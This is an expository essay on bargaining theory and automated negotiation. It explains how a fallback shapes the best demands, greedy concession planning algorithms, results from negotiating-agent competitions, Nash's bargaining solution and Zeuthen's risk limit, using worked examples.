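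For a risk-neutral agent the ratio is *x* − *r*. For the square-root agent with no fallback it is 2*x*, twice as much as for the risk-neutral agent. With a fallback of 0.2 and a demand of 5/9, it is only 25 per cent above the risk-neutral figure. The utility curve is the same, but a refusal no longer takes the agent to the part of it where caution matters most.

A risk-averse agent does not always raise its ask more than a risk-neutral one when its fallback improves. Suppose an agent needs half the pie and values anything beyond that at half the rate. Its utility curve flattens, so it is risk-averse, but it should ask for 0.5 whether its fallback is 0 or 0.2.

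Being richer explains only part of the increase in the square-root agent's demand. If the agent received 0.2 whether or not the opponent accepted, its best demand would rise from 0.33 to 0.44, compared with 0.56 when it receives the 0.2 only after a refusal. The unconditional payment would not change a risk-neutral agent's demand.

Job search involves the same trade-off, since better-paid jobs can be harder to get. In the model in *Efficient Unemployment Insurance* (Acemoglu and Shimer, 1999), greater risk aversion lowers wages and unemployment. Unemployment insurance has the opposite effect, because insured workers look for high-wage jobs with a high risk of unemployment. When workers are risk-averse, a moderate level of insurance increases the economy's output. Insurance reduces what workers lose if they fail to get a job, without changing their preferences.

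### What choices reveal about attitude

An observer who sees only that Bo has switched to sushi can't tell whether Bo's attitude to risk has changed. *Outside options and risk attitude* distinguishes a person's "true" attitude from the "effective" attitude that shows in their choices. In its model, a person sees how a gamble turns out and can then exchange the result for an outside option. Bo is in this position because the freezer meal replaces the bad result of a refusal.

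According to the paper's main theorem, gaining an outside option always makes a person's choices less risk-averse. The theorem also shows that, under mild conditions, any observed fall in risk aversion could be explained by the person gaining some outside option. So an observer who doesn't know a person's outside option can conclude only that the person's true attitude is at least as risk-averse as their choices suggest.

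The first half is an old idea. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that people who would never risk their fortunes in a private partnership would put money into companies that limited their losses. *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow* (2026) extends the result to "rationally inattentive" agents, for whom attention takes effort.

Other changes in circumstances have less consistent effects. If a person's income becomes uncertain for unrelated reasons, for instance, they may become more or less willing to gamble. *Outside options and risk attitude* proves that, among changes that replace each outcome with a lottery, only those equivalent to adding an outside option reduce risk aversion whatever the person's true attitude to risk.

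The same mathematics suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. A guaranteed fallback flattens the effective utility curve below the fallback's value and leaves the curve unchanged above it, so the fallback should not affect choices between gambles whose outcomes are all worth more than it.

Suppose Aruna has a firm bid of £55,000 for her house and can choose between a buyer who will pay £60,000 and one who will pay either £56,000 or £66,000, depending on a coin toss. The bid is irrelevant to this choice because either buyer would pay more. If she would have taken the £60,000 before the bid arrived but now prefers the coin toss, the reason can't be that the bid reduces what she would lose by refusing an offer. A change in her attitude to risk is then a plausible explanation.

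### Loss aversion as a rival explanation

A fallback could also change behaviour by altering what a person regards as a loss. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, with both measured from a reference point. A firm bid of £55,000 is a natural reference point for Aruna, who might then see anything less as a loss.

While the bid remains available, this makes no difference to her best price. A refusal leaves her with £55,000, and she won't ask for less than that, so no outcome counts as a loss. In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues prove a similar result for alternating offers without a deadline. When the parties' outside options are their reference points, loss aversion has no effect on the equilibrium, because neither party ever gets less than its outside option. Their experimental results were consistent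 with this prediction.

Loss aversion does matter if the person has given up the outside option but still measures outcomes against it. *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability* (Sawa, 2021) studies a game in which two players must give up their outside options before they bargain over a pie. Each then names a demand, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than the pie. A player who gave up a more valuable option therefore feels a larger loss if bargaining fails.

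Sawa works out which division of the pie would prevail in the long run among players who respond to past demands and occasionally make mistakes. He gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains, a standard estimate from psychology. With that weighting, a player who gave up an option worth anything up to 49.94 per cent of the pie ends up with less than half, and so less than an opponent who had no option to give up.

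These preferences also make people most sensitive to changes near their reference point, which has the opposite effect. A player whose share is only a little above the forgone option resists even small concessions. In Sawa's model, this resistance outweighs the first effect when the forgone option is large enough, and the player then gets more than half.

Withdrawing the fallback before the offer is therefore another way to tell the explanations apart. Aruna's best price was £62,000 with no bid and £64,500 with the firm bid. If the second buyer drops out before she names a price, a refusal again leaves her with a house worth £50,000 to her, and she should go back to £62,000. But if she still regards anything under £55,000 as a loss, weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and otherwise has linear utility, her best price is about £58,900, lower than if the second buyer had never appeared.

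Repetition can also help, because most of the luck averages out, so a person's attitude to risk has less effect on their choices. In *A pure variation of risk in private-value auctions*, Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh (2008) had participants submit a bidding strategy that counted for either one auction or fifty. When the winner paid their own bid, bids were significantly closer to the risk-neutral prediction with fifty auctions than with one.

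A negotiator could likewise make the same demand of many separate opponents and receive the average result. The square-root agent would then ask for 0.5 without a fallback and 0.6 with a fallback of 0.2, as a risk-neutral agent would. Averaging would eliminate a shift caused only by a new taste for gambling, but not one that occurs because the agent loses less when refused.

All these tests can still mislead if the negotiator's beliefs have changed. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, considers a bargainer who will receive either 100 or 200, with equal chances, if the talks fail. A risk-neutral bargainer should accept 150 or more. One with square-root utility should accept about 146 or more, but if they wrongly put the chance of 200 at 54 per cent, their limit rises to about 150. An unbiased, risk-neutral bargainer and a risk-averse optimist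 can therefore accept nearly the same settlements, so Dickinson measures beliefs and risk attitudes separately. Aruna could be asked before and after the bid how likely she thinks Mohan is to pay £62,000, in case the bid has also raised her estimate.

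## Several offers before a deadline

If Bo has time for two proposals, a refusal of the first doesn't send Bo straight to the freezer meal, because Bo can still suggest a second restaurant. For every offer but the last, the continuation value *V* therefore takes the place of *r* in the formula for a single offer:

expected utility = *V* + *a* · (*u* − *V*).

The fallback affects these earlier offers only through *V*, which also depends on how good the remaining offers are.

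### Two proposals for dinner

Suppose that Ace's answer about one restaurant doesn't change the chance that Ace accepts another, and that Bo never proposes the same place twice. Bo then has six possible plans.

| Plan | Chance of no dinner | Expected utility if *r* = 0 | Expected utility if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, then fast food | 0.08 | 0.396 | 0.412 |
| Sushi, then Italian | 0.48 | 0.340 | 0.436 |
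| Italian, then fast food | 0.06 | 0.362 | 0.374 |
| Italian, then sushi | 0.48 | 0.308 | 0.404 |
| Fast food, then Italian | 0.06 | 0.290 | 0.302 |
| Fast food, then sushi | 0.08 | 0.288 | 0.304 |

Bo should propose sushi first, whether he has no fallback or a fallback of 0.2. The fallback changes only the second proposal, from fast food to the Italian.

With a single proposal and no fallback, Bo's best choice was fast food. Now Bo can propose sushi first, then fast food if sushi is refused. The chance to make that second proposal is worth 0.27, and it affects the first proposal just as a fallback of 0.27 would. Sushi is already the boldest restaurant Bo can suggest, so the freezer meal can't make the first proposal any bolder. In the second round, however, Bo gets only *r* after a refusal, and the Italian becomes a better proposal than fast food once *r* exceeds 0.14.

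The fallback does not change the first proposal, but it raises the chance of no dinner from 8 to 48 per cent.

The earlier proof about single offers also works for plans. A plan's expected utility is an amount that doesn't depend on *r*, plus *r* times the chance that the opponent refuses every offer. So when *r* rises, the best plan's chance of ending without a deal never falls. But the extra boldness can come at any point in the sequence of offers.

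With three proposals, Bo should suggest sushi, the Italian and fast food, in that order, whether the fallback is 0 or 0.2. Once there is a round for every possible deal, the fallback affects only where to stop. For example, an agent with a fallback of 0.4 would leave out fast food.

### Why the offers go out in falling order

In the table, each pair of restaurants does better when the one Bo prefers comes first. More generally, an agent should make the offers in its best plan in order of their utility to itself, highest first. Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues (2015) call this result the Concession Lemma in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*.

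To prove it, take a plan in which offer *x* comes immediately before offer *y*, although *y* is worth more to the proposer. Let *V* be the continuation value if the opponent refuses both. The two possible orders are worth

*x* first: *a*(x) · *u*(x) + [1 − *a*(x)] · *a*(y) · *u*(y) + [1 − *a*(x)] · [1 − *a*(y)] · *V*

*y* first: *a*(y) · *u*(y) + [1 − *a*(y)] · *a*(x) · *u*(x) + [1 − *a*(x)] · [1 − *a*(y)] · *V*.

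The last terms are identical. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

*a*(x) · *a*(y) · [*u*(y) − *u*(x)],

which is positive if the opponent might accept either offer. Swapping the two therefore improves the plan, and the agent can go on swapping neighbours until the whole plan is in falling order.

The order of the offers matters only if the opponent would accept both, because then the agent gets whichever comes first. For example, putting sushi before fast food gains Bo 0.2 · 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.108, the difference between 0.396 and 0.288. The fallback appears only inside *V*, so the lemma holds for any reservation value.

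The lemma explains why an agent should make concessions even if it expects nothing in return, but not how large they should be. The standard concession strategies in negotiating software follow a preset curve. An agent using the Boulware strategy, for instance, barely concedes until the deadline is close, while a Conceder gives way early. Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues object that designers choose such curves rather arbitrarily.

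### Choosing the offers one at a time

Once the order is settled, the agent only has to decide which offers to include. Trying every combination is feasible only in the smallest negotiations. With 1,600 possible deals and 15 rounds, there are about 8 × 10³⁵ sets to compare.

Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues' Greedy Concession Algorithm builds the set one offer at a time:

1. Estimate the chance that the opponent would accept each possible deal.
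2. Start with the offer that has the highest expected utility on its own.
3. Try each remaining offer in its proper place in the falling order, and add the one that most improves the whole plan.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is an offer for every round.
5. Send the offers in falling order of utility, and plan again if an exchange with the opponent changes the estimates.

In their model, a failed negotiation is worth nothing. Florijn and colleagues' algorithm, MIA-RVelous, uses the same greedy approach for an agent that receives *r* if the opponent refuses every offer. Kapur and Hong (2022), in *The College Application Problem*, study a student who has a fallback if no college admits her. They show that subtracting the fallback's value from every utility lowers the value of each set of applications by the same amount, so the best set stays the same. A negotiator can likewise discard every offer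 worth less than *r*, replace each remaining utility *u* with the margin *u* − *r*, and plan as if failure were worth nothing.

Kapur and Hong also give a convenient way to do step 3. After adding an offer *k* to the plan, adjust the margins of the others:

- An offer worth less than *k* comes after it, so it matters only if the opponent refuses *k*. Multiply its margin by 1 − *a*(k).
- An offer worth more than *k* comes before it, and if the opponent accepts it, the agent gives up the chance of getting *k*. Subtract *a*(k) times the margin of *k* from its margin.

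The next offer to add is the one with the largest product of adjusted margin and acceptance probability. The products for Bo's two proposals are as follows.

| Fallback | Step | Fast food | Italian | Sushi | Add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 0.270 | 0.200 | 0.180 | Fast food |
| 0 | Second | – | 0.092 | 0.126 | Sushi |
| 0.2 | First | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.140 | Sushi |
| 0.2 | Second | 0.072 | 0.096 | – | Italian |

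The products of the chosen restaurants add up to the plan's expected gain over the fallback. Without a fallback, this gain is 0.270 + 0.126 = 0.396. With a fallback of 0.2, it is 0.140 + 0.096 = 0.236, and adding the fallback gives a total of 0.436. The algorithm can add offers in a different order from the one in which the agent makes them. Without a fallback, it adds fast food first, but Bo proposes fast food last.

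### Why the greedy method finds the best plan

Greedy methods work here, although they often fail elsewhere because the best first choice need not belong to the best combination. They work because the problem corresponds to one in economics that Chade and Smith (2006) had already solved in *Simultaneous Search*. In that problem, a student applies to several colleges at once and attends the best one that admits her. Similarly, a negotiator who makes offers from most to least preferred ends up with the best offer on the list that the opponent would accept, just as if it had sent the whole list at once and chosen among the offers the opponent approved.

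Chade and Smith proved that adding one college at a time produces the best set of applications. Kapur and Hong's shorter proof shows that the best sets are nested, so the best plan with two offers includes the best single offer, the best plan with three includes those two, and so on.

Let *j* be the best single offer, and consider any pair, *l* followed by *k*, that doesn't include it. Replacing *k* with *j* gives a pair that is at least as good, because if the opponent refuses *l*, the agent now makes the best possible last offer. If *j* is worth more than *l*, putting *j* first improves the plan further. Some best pair must therefore include *j*.

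The argument for larger sets is similar. We take the best plan with one more offer than before, keep its top offer, and replace the rest with the best smaller plan. If the top offer is already in the smaller plan, we set it aside, adjust the other margins as above, and repeat the argument for what remains.

A simpler rule is to pick the offers with the highest individual expected utilities. If Bo has no fallback, this rule picks the Italian and fast food, which together are worth 0.362, compared with 0.396 for the best set. Chade and Smith show that the best set is always at least as ambitious as the set this rule picks. The rule gives too much weight to a second safe offer, which is useful only if the opponent refuses the first.

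Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues also allow for negotiations in which each additional offer has a cost. As long as each extra offer costs at least as much as the one before, the greedy method remains optimal, and the agent stops adding offers when the next one would cost more than it gains. Suppose each proposal costs Bo 0.1. Without a fallback, the third proposal would add only 0.074, so Bo should plan two. With a fallback of 0.2, the second proposal would add only 0.096, so Bo should propose only sushi. A better fallback can shorten a costly negotiation but never lengthen it, because each added offer makes the agent less likely to end up with its fallback and so gains less when the fallback is worth more.

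The method can fail when some offers cost more than others. Kapur and Hong give an example with three colleges, each with a one-half chance of admitting the student. Two are worth 1 each and charge a fee of 1, and the third is worth 219 and charges 3. With a budget of 2, the student should apply to the first two, but with a budget of 3 she should apply only to the third. Kapur and Hong prove that the general problem with unequal fees is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

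### Running time

Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues give the running time of their Greedy Concession Algorithm as O(*n*² log *n*) for *n* possible deals, meaning that it grows no faster than *n*² log *n*. Florijn and colleagues give O(*n*²*D*) for MIA-RVelous, where *D* is the number of rounds. In *Optimal time-based strategy for automated negotiation*, Mohammad (2023) gives O(*n*²*D*) for the Greedy Concession Algorithm too, because he counts the work of recalculating the whole plan's expected utility for every candidate.

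Mohammad's faster version, Quick GCA, avoids that recalculation. For each position in the plan, it stores the chance that the negotiation will reach that position and the expected utility from the offers before it. It then needs only a few operations to calculate the effect of inserting a new offer, however long the plan is, so the running time falls to O(*nD*). With 1,600 deals and 15 rounds, *n*²*D* is about 38 million and *nD* is 24,000. Kapur and Hong's method of adjusting margins is equally fast.

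Mohammad adds the fallback to the end of the plan as an offer that the opponent is certain to accept. He also shows that the greedy method still works if the agent may repeat offers and the opponent decides afresh each time. If Ace decided this way, Bo's best plan with a fallback of 0.2 would be to propose sushi twice, for an expected utility of 0.452.

### Dividing the pie over several rounds

Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues work out the best plan for dividing a pie when the opponent refuses a demand for *x* with probability *x*. Let *B*ⱼ be the best demand with *j* rounds left and *U*ⱼ the expected utility of continuing from there. For the last demand, the single-offer result gives

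*B*₁ = (1 + *r*)/2 and *U*₁ = (1 + *r*)²/4 = *B*₁².

With two rounds left, a refusal leaves the agent with *U*₁ instead of *r*. The same calculation then gives a demand of (1 + *U*₁)/2, whose expected utility is again its square. Repeating the step for each earlier round gives

*B*ⱼ₊₁ = ½ + ½*B*ⱼ² and *U*ⱼ = *B*ⱼ².

| Rounds left | Best demand if *r* = 0 | Best demand if *r* = 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
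| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.680 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.731 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.794 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.007 |

An agent with three rounds and no fallback should therefore ask for 0.695, then 0.625 and then 0.5. With each additional round, the agent starts with a bolder demand and then follows the existing plan. Bo's second proposal could instead be a safer one added at the end, because no available option was bolder than sushi.

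A better fallback and a longer deadline both raise the opening demand, but the fallback matters less when there are more rounds, because the agent receives *r* only if the opponent refuses every demand. With three rounds and no fallback, the chance that the opponent refuses both later demands is 0.625 · 0.5, or about 0.31. A small increase in *r* therefore raises the continuation value by about 31 per cent of that increase, and the opening demand by half that, or about 16 per cent. With a single round, the demand rises by 50 per cent of the increase.

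A fallback can also be measured in rounds. One round of negotiation is worth 0.25 to an agent with no fallback, so an agent with a fallback of 0.25 should make the same demands as an agent with no fallback and one more round. The fallback of 0.2 in the table is worth slightly less than a round. An extra round makes a large difference to an agent with only one round left, but hardly any to an agent with ten.

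Suppose a seller has a fallback of $250,000 and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $250,000 and $300,000. According to Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues, the seller should ask for $275,000 with one round left, $281,250 with two, $293,055 with ten and $299,060 with a hundred.

The same recurrence determines when an agent should accept an offer. Suppose the agent makes no offers but receives a fixed number of them, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. With no fallback and *j* offers still to come, it should accept anything worth at least *B*ⱼ. A fallback raises this threshold less than it raises the demands of an agent that makes offers. With one offer still to come, waiting is worth ½ + ½*r*², so a fallback of 0.2 raises the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.52. The effect is smaller because an agent waiting for an offer benefits from the fallback only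 if the offer is worth less than 0.2, while an agent making the last offer can raise its demand to take advantage of the fallback.

### Deals with several issues

When a deal covers several issues, some agreements are good for both sides, and the greedy method tends to include them. Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues apply it to a negotiation between a bicycle-parts manufacturer and a bicycle builder over price, delivery, payment and other terms, with 180 possible deals. They assume that the opponent's chance of accepting a deal equals the opponent's utility from it. The first deal the method adds to the plan is therefore the one with the largest product of the two parties' utilities. Nash's bargaining theory selects the same deal when failure is worth nothing to either party.

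The agent makes the chosen offers in its own order of preference. The ninth deal to enter the manufacturer's plan is worth 0.58 to the manufacturer and 0.78 to the builder. It ranks 47th in the manufacturer's order, so it comes late in any plan that also includes many of the 46 deals the manufacturer likes better.

### What the plans assume

All these calculations assume that a refusal leaves the chances of the remaining offers unchanged. This assumption may be roughly right for restaurants, since someone who dislikes sushi may still want a burger. It is less plausible for prices, because a buyer who refuses $281,250 has revealed something about their limit. Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues acknowledge that their seller therefore overestimates its prospects, and that the overestimate grows with the number of rounds.

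The Concession Lemma and the greedy method also require acceptance probabilities to stay the same over time. Mohammad gives counterexamples to both. In one, the best single offer has a 93 per cent chance of acceptance in the first round but only 30 per cent in the second, while another offer's chance rises from 23 to 93 per cent. The best two-round plan opens with a bolder offer than either, then makes the offer whose chance has risen, and never uses the best single offer. In the other counterexample, every offer becomes less acceptable over time, but at different rates. The best seven-round plan repeats the agent's favourite deal five times, switches to a less valuable one in the sixth round, and returns to the favourite in the last.

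### Tests against other negotiating agents

Both groups tested their plans against entrants in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest that began in 2010. Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues used negotiations of 1 to 100 rounds over how to divide a pie. Their agent made its planned demands to six opponents, including the top three agents from the 2012 competition. For comparison, they also ran each opponent's strategy in their agent's place. Their agent scored significantly higher than all six at every number of rounds. Its lead was largest with a single round, where many of the others asked for too much and got no deal.

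Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues compared their Greedy Concession Algorithm with the winners of the first three competitions and a simple agent that concedes at a steady rate. They used four negotiations with between 27 and 1,600 possible deals and deadlines of 5 to 25 rounds, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Before each run, they drew at random which deals the opponent would accept, using probabilities that they gave to their algorithm. With 15 rounds, the algorithm scored 0.95 in the largest negotiation, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the others. In the smallest, it scored 0.88, the same as the best of the others.

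They point out that this advantage was expected, because only their agent used the acceptance probabilities optimally. In both sets of simulations, a failed negotiation was worth nothing to the planning agent, so the results are evidence about planning but not about the effect of a fallback. Mohammad later adapted the method to opponents whose acceptance probabilities change over time, and his agents outperformed earlier ANAC winners in a wide variety of negotiations.

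Beating ANAC winners has since turned out to be a weaker test than it seemed. De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy*, introduced MiCRO, an agent that doesn't estimate acceptance probabilities. MiCRO ranks the possible deals by their value to itself, offers the best one first, and moves one place down the list each time the opponent makes a new offer. If the opponent repeats an old offer, MiCRO repeats one of its own. It outperformed the strongest entrants from 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019, and De Jonge concludes that the simple negotiations from the early competitions, which researchers still widely use, are too easy to serve as a benchmark.

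MiCRO uses its reservation value only as a floor and makes no offers below it. Its list of offers is also the best plan for an agent with enough rounds to propose every acceptable deal. That agent's reservation value likewise determines only where it stops.

Both Baarslag papers report average scores, which depend on which opponents take part. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, concludes that such averages don't give a robust ranking. Renting analysed 427,500 sessions between the 19 agents in the 2022 competition. Agents that learned from earlier encounters had higher average scores than those that did not. But a simple strategy without such learning formed an equilibrium, meaning that if both sides used it, neither could do better by switching to another entrant's strategy.

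## The fallback as a threat point in Nash's theory

The calculations so far have represented the opponent as a list of acceptance probabilities. In bargaining theory, the opponent has utilities and a fallback too, and the problem is to determine which agreement the two parties will reach. In Nash's theory, a party with a better fallback gets a larger share. When the parties are dividing a pie, that share can equal the best single demand, even though nobody in Nash's theory refuses an offer.

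### Nash's bargaining problem

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities (*u*₁, *u*₂) that the parties could obtain through some agreement, including an agreement to draw lots. The disagreement point *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂) is what they get if they fail to agree. Nash assumed that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. His solution rests on four conditions, or axioms:

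- No other feasible agreement is better for both parties.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- The units in which each party's utility is measured make no difference.
- Removing agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice.

Only one rule satisfies all four. The parties choose the agreement with the largest value of

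(*u*₁ − *d*₁) · (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

which economists call the Nash product. To prove it, rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a pair and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. Now enlarge the feasible set to a symmetric one that still contains no pair adding up to more than 2. In the larger set, the first two axioms select (1, 1). Removing the added agreements doesn't change the choice, so (1, 1) is the solution of the original problem too.

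In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have a few possessions to trade and no money. The solution is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. (Their scales are separate, so these numbers don't mean that Bill did better than Jack.)

Suppose Bill could instead make a trade worth 6 to him with somebody else. The product of Bill's and Jack's gains over their fallbacks is then (12 − 6) · 5 = 30 for the original swap. If Bill keeps the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the product is (14 − 6) · 4 = 32. Nash's solution picks the larger product, so Bill now keeps the ball and the rest of the swap stays the same.

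When the parties can pay each other and each values every extra pound the same, Nash's solution gives them equal gains over what they would get without a deal. If Aruna and Mohan knew each other's limits, they would agree on £60,000, halfway between her £50,000 and his £70,000. If the firm bid of £55,000 were her disagreement payoff, the price would be £62,500, though many economists would not use such a bid as the disagreement point.

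### One product with two meanings

Suppose two parties divide a pie of size 1, and party 1 has a fallback worth *r* while party 2 has none. The disagreement point is (*r*, 0), and if party 1 gets *x*, the Nash product is

(*x* − *r*) · (1 − *x*).

The Nash product (*x* − *r*)(1 − *x*) is largest at *x* = (1 + *r*)/2, which gives each party half of the surplus 1 − *r*. This is also the best single demand when the opponent accepts a demand for *x* with probability 1 − *x*, because the proposer's expected gain over the fallback is then the same product. But 1 − *x* is party 2's gain from the agreement in Nash's problem, and the probability of acceptance in the single-demand problem.

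With a fallback of 0.2, both calculations give 0.6. Nash's party 1 receives 0.6 for certain, while the lone proposer asks for 0.6, is refused three times in five, and has an expected utility of 0.36. With a better fallback, the lone proposer is refused more often. In Nash's theory, the parties still always agree, but on different terms. The terms change only if the opponent knows about the fallback, whereas the lone proposer can benefit from a secret one.

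The two answers match only if the chance of acceptance is proportional to the opponent's gain. If the opponent accepted with probability (1 − *x*)², the best single demand would be (1 + 2*r*)/3, or 0.47 with a fallback of 0.2. This is also the share given by a nonsymmetric version of Nash's solution, which drops the second axiom and raises the parties' gains to different powers before multiplying them. The match is not evidence that real bargainers will split the surplus equally, and Nash's axioms give no reason to think that the chance of acceptance falls linearly as the demand rises.

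Anbar and Kalai (1978), in *A one-shot bargaining problem*, put both parties in the lone proposer's position. Each makes one irreversible claim without knowing the other's. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, explains that the claims match Nash's solution if each party thinks the other's claim is equally likely to be anywhere in the possible range. Suppose party 1 has a fallback of 0.2 and party 2 knows that it will not claim less. Party 1 then claims 0.6 and expects a 40 per cent chance of success, while party 2 claims 0.4 and expects a 50 per cent chance. In fact the two claims add up to 1, so both succeed.

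So each party's belief about the other is wrong. The economist Alvin Roth raised this objection in 1979. Nakayama adds that such a model needs an explanation of where the beliefs come from. He requires that the claims use up everything available, that the outcome be the most probable one given the parties' beliefs, and that the beliefs stay the same when the feasible set changes very slightly. These conditions imply that the beliefs are linear near the solution and that the solution is Nash's.

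The first requirement alone is not enough. If neither party has a fallback, party 1 might think its chance of success is the square of what it leaves for party 2, and party 2 might think its own chance is the square root of what it leaves for party 1. They would then claim one third and two thirds, which also add up to 1.

Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019), in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, avoid the conflict of beliefs by introducing a mediator who proposes a deal that both parties must accept. If the mediator regards their answers as independent, the chance of agreement is the product of each party's probability of accepting. If the mediator also thinks that party 1's minimum acceptable share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and party 2's anywhere from 0 to 1, the proposal that maximises this chance again gives party 1 a share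 of 0.6, but the chance that both accept is only 0.5 · 0.4, or 20 per cent.

### Caution and boldness

The two problems also have the same solution when a party dislikes risk. When the square-root agent bargains with a risk-neutral party, Nash's solution gives the agent 1/3 of the pie with no fallback and 5/9 with a fallback of 0.2. These shares equal the agent's best single demands in the same two cases.

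The shares and the demands match because of the fear of ruin, the ratio that equals 1 − *x* at the lone proposer's best demand. A risk-neutral opponent with no fallback also has a fear of ruin of 1 − *x*. In general, Nash's solution divides the pie where the two parties' fears of ruin are equal. The inverse of the fear of ruin is called boldness, so the parties are also equally bold there. A better fallback makes a party bolder at any given division, so its share has to rise until the two are equally bold again. *Bargaining and boldness*, by Burgos, Grant and Kajii, studies bargaining among several people with more general attitudes to risk.

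A party that becomes more risk-averse normally gets less. Volij and Winter (2002) call this one of the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature, but they also find a case, outside expected utility theory, in which more risk aversion increases a party's share.

Players also face strategic risk, which is uncertainty about how the bargaining itself will turn out. Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, shows that how much the opportunity to bargain is worth to a player depends on the player's attitude to this risk. For a player who is neutral towards it, the opportunity is worth exactly the payoff in Nash's solution.

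### Zeuthen's risk limit

Twenty years before Nash's paper, Zeuthen had proposed a theory of who should concede during a negotiation. Each party compares accepting the other's current offer with insisting on its own, at the risk that the other side ends the talks. Suppose party 1's own offer is worth 0.8 to it and the other's offer is worth 0.5. If *p* is the chance that the talks end, insisting is better as long as

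(1 − *p*) · 0.8 + *p* · *d*₁ > 0.5.

The largest *p* that party 1 can tolerate is its risk limit:

risk limit = (own offer − other's offer) / (own offer − *d*₁).

The numerator is what the party would lose by accepting the other's offer, and the denominator is what it would lose if the talks failed. A better fallback reduces only the denominator, so the limit rises. According to Zeuthen, the party with the lower limit should make the next concession.

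Suppose the parties are dividing a pie, so the same two offers are worth 0.2 and 0.5 to party 2. With no fallback, party 2's limit is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6.

| Party 1's fallback | Party 1's risk limit | Party 2's risk limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.6 | Party 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Party 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | Party 2 |

Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, connected Zeuthen's rule to Nash's solution. Measure each party's utility from its disagreement payoff, and call the two offers A and B, with A proposed by party 1. Party 1 has the lower limit if

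[*u*₁(A) − *u*₁(B)] / *u*₁(A) < [*u*₂(B) − *u*₂(A)] / *u*₂(B).

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term leaves

*u*₁(A) · *u*₂(A) < *u*₁(B) · *u*₂(B).

The party whose offer has the smaller Nash product must therefore concede, and the other party has to respond only once the new offer has the larger product. With a fallback of 0.2, party 1's demand for 0.8 has a product of 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12, and party 2's offer of 0.5 has a product of 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15. Party 1 has to lower its demand to just under 0.7 before party 2 must respond. The offers then approach each other until they meet at 0.6, Nash's solution. When the offers are close together, each party's risk limit is roughly the gap between the offers times the party's boldness, so under Zeuthen's rule the less bold party gives way.

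### Why would the other side quit?

Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, point out two oddities in this account. Each party worries that the other will quit but does not consider quitting itself. Each also treats its offer as final, although both expect to keep making concessions.

If the payoff from quitting never changes, a rational party should either quit at once or not at all. Dias and Vetschera therefore assume that a party quits only if an attractive outside option, such as a new trading partner, appears during the talks. Each party can then reasonably worry that the other will leave, even if neither has a reason to leave now. The party left behind receives its disagreement payoff, so its existing fallback still raises its risk limit.

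To deal with the second oddity, they give each party a level of confidence, γ, between 0 and 1. If the other side doesn't quit, the party expects a utility of γ times the value of its own offer plus (1 − γ) times the value of the other side's offer. In the example with a fallback of 0.2, party 1 with γ = 0.5 expects 0.65, halfway between 0.8 and 0.5. Its risk limit is then (0.65 − 0.5)/(0.65 − 0.2), or about 0.33 instead of 0.5.

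If neither party's utility curve bends upwards, the concessions lead to a nonsymmetric Nash solution, with each party's gain raised to the power of its confidence. When a pie is being divided between two risk-neutral parties, party 1 gets

*r* + (1 − *r*) · γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂).

Only the ratio of the two confidence levels matters. If they are equal, party 1 gets the usual (1 + *r*)/2, even if both are low. If party 1 is twice as confident as party 2, it gets 0.67 with no fallback and 0.73 with a fallback of 0.2. The fallback adds less to the share of a more confident party because it shrinks the surplus, most of which goes to that party.

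Dias and Vetschera also simulated negotiations with utility curves of arbitrary shape. A seller with a confidence of 0.95 facing a buyer with 0.05 averaged about a third more utility than in Nash's symmetric solution. When the levels were reversed, the seller averaged about half the utility of Nash's solution.

However, the model compares only the risks that the parties could tolerate, so the actual chance that a better option appears for party 2 has no effect on the predicted agreement. If party 1 could tolerate a 50 per cent risk of losing the deal but knew that the actual risk was only 1 per cent, it would have little reason to concede just because party 2 could tolerate 60 per cent.

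### Demands under uncertainty

In his 1953 paper, Nash supported his solution with a game. The parties name their demands at the same time and cannot change them. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. The difficulty is that nearly any division is an equilibrium. If party 2 demands 0.7, party 1 can do no better than demand 0.3, as long as its fallback is worth less than that.

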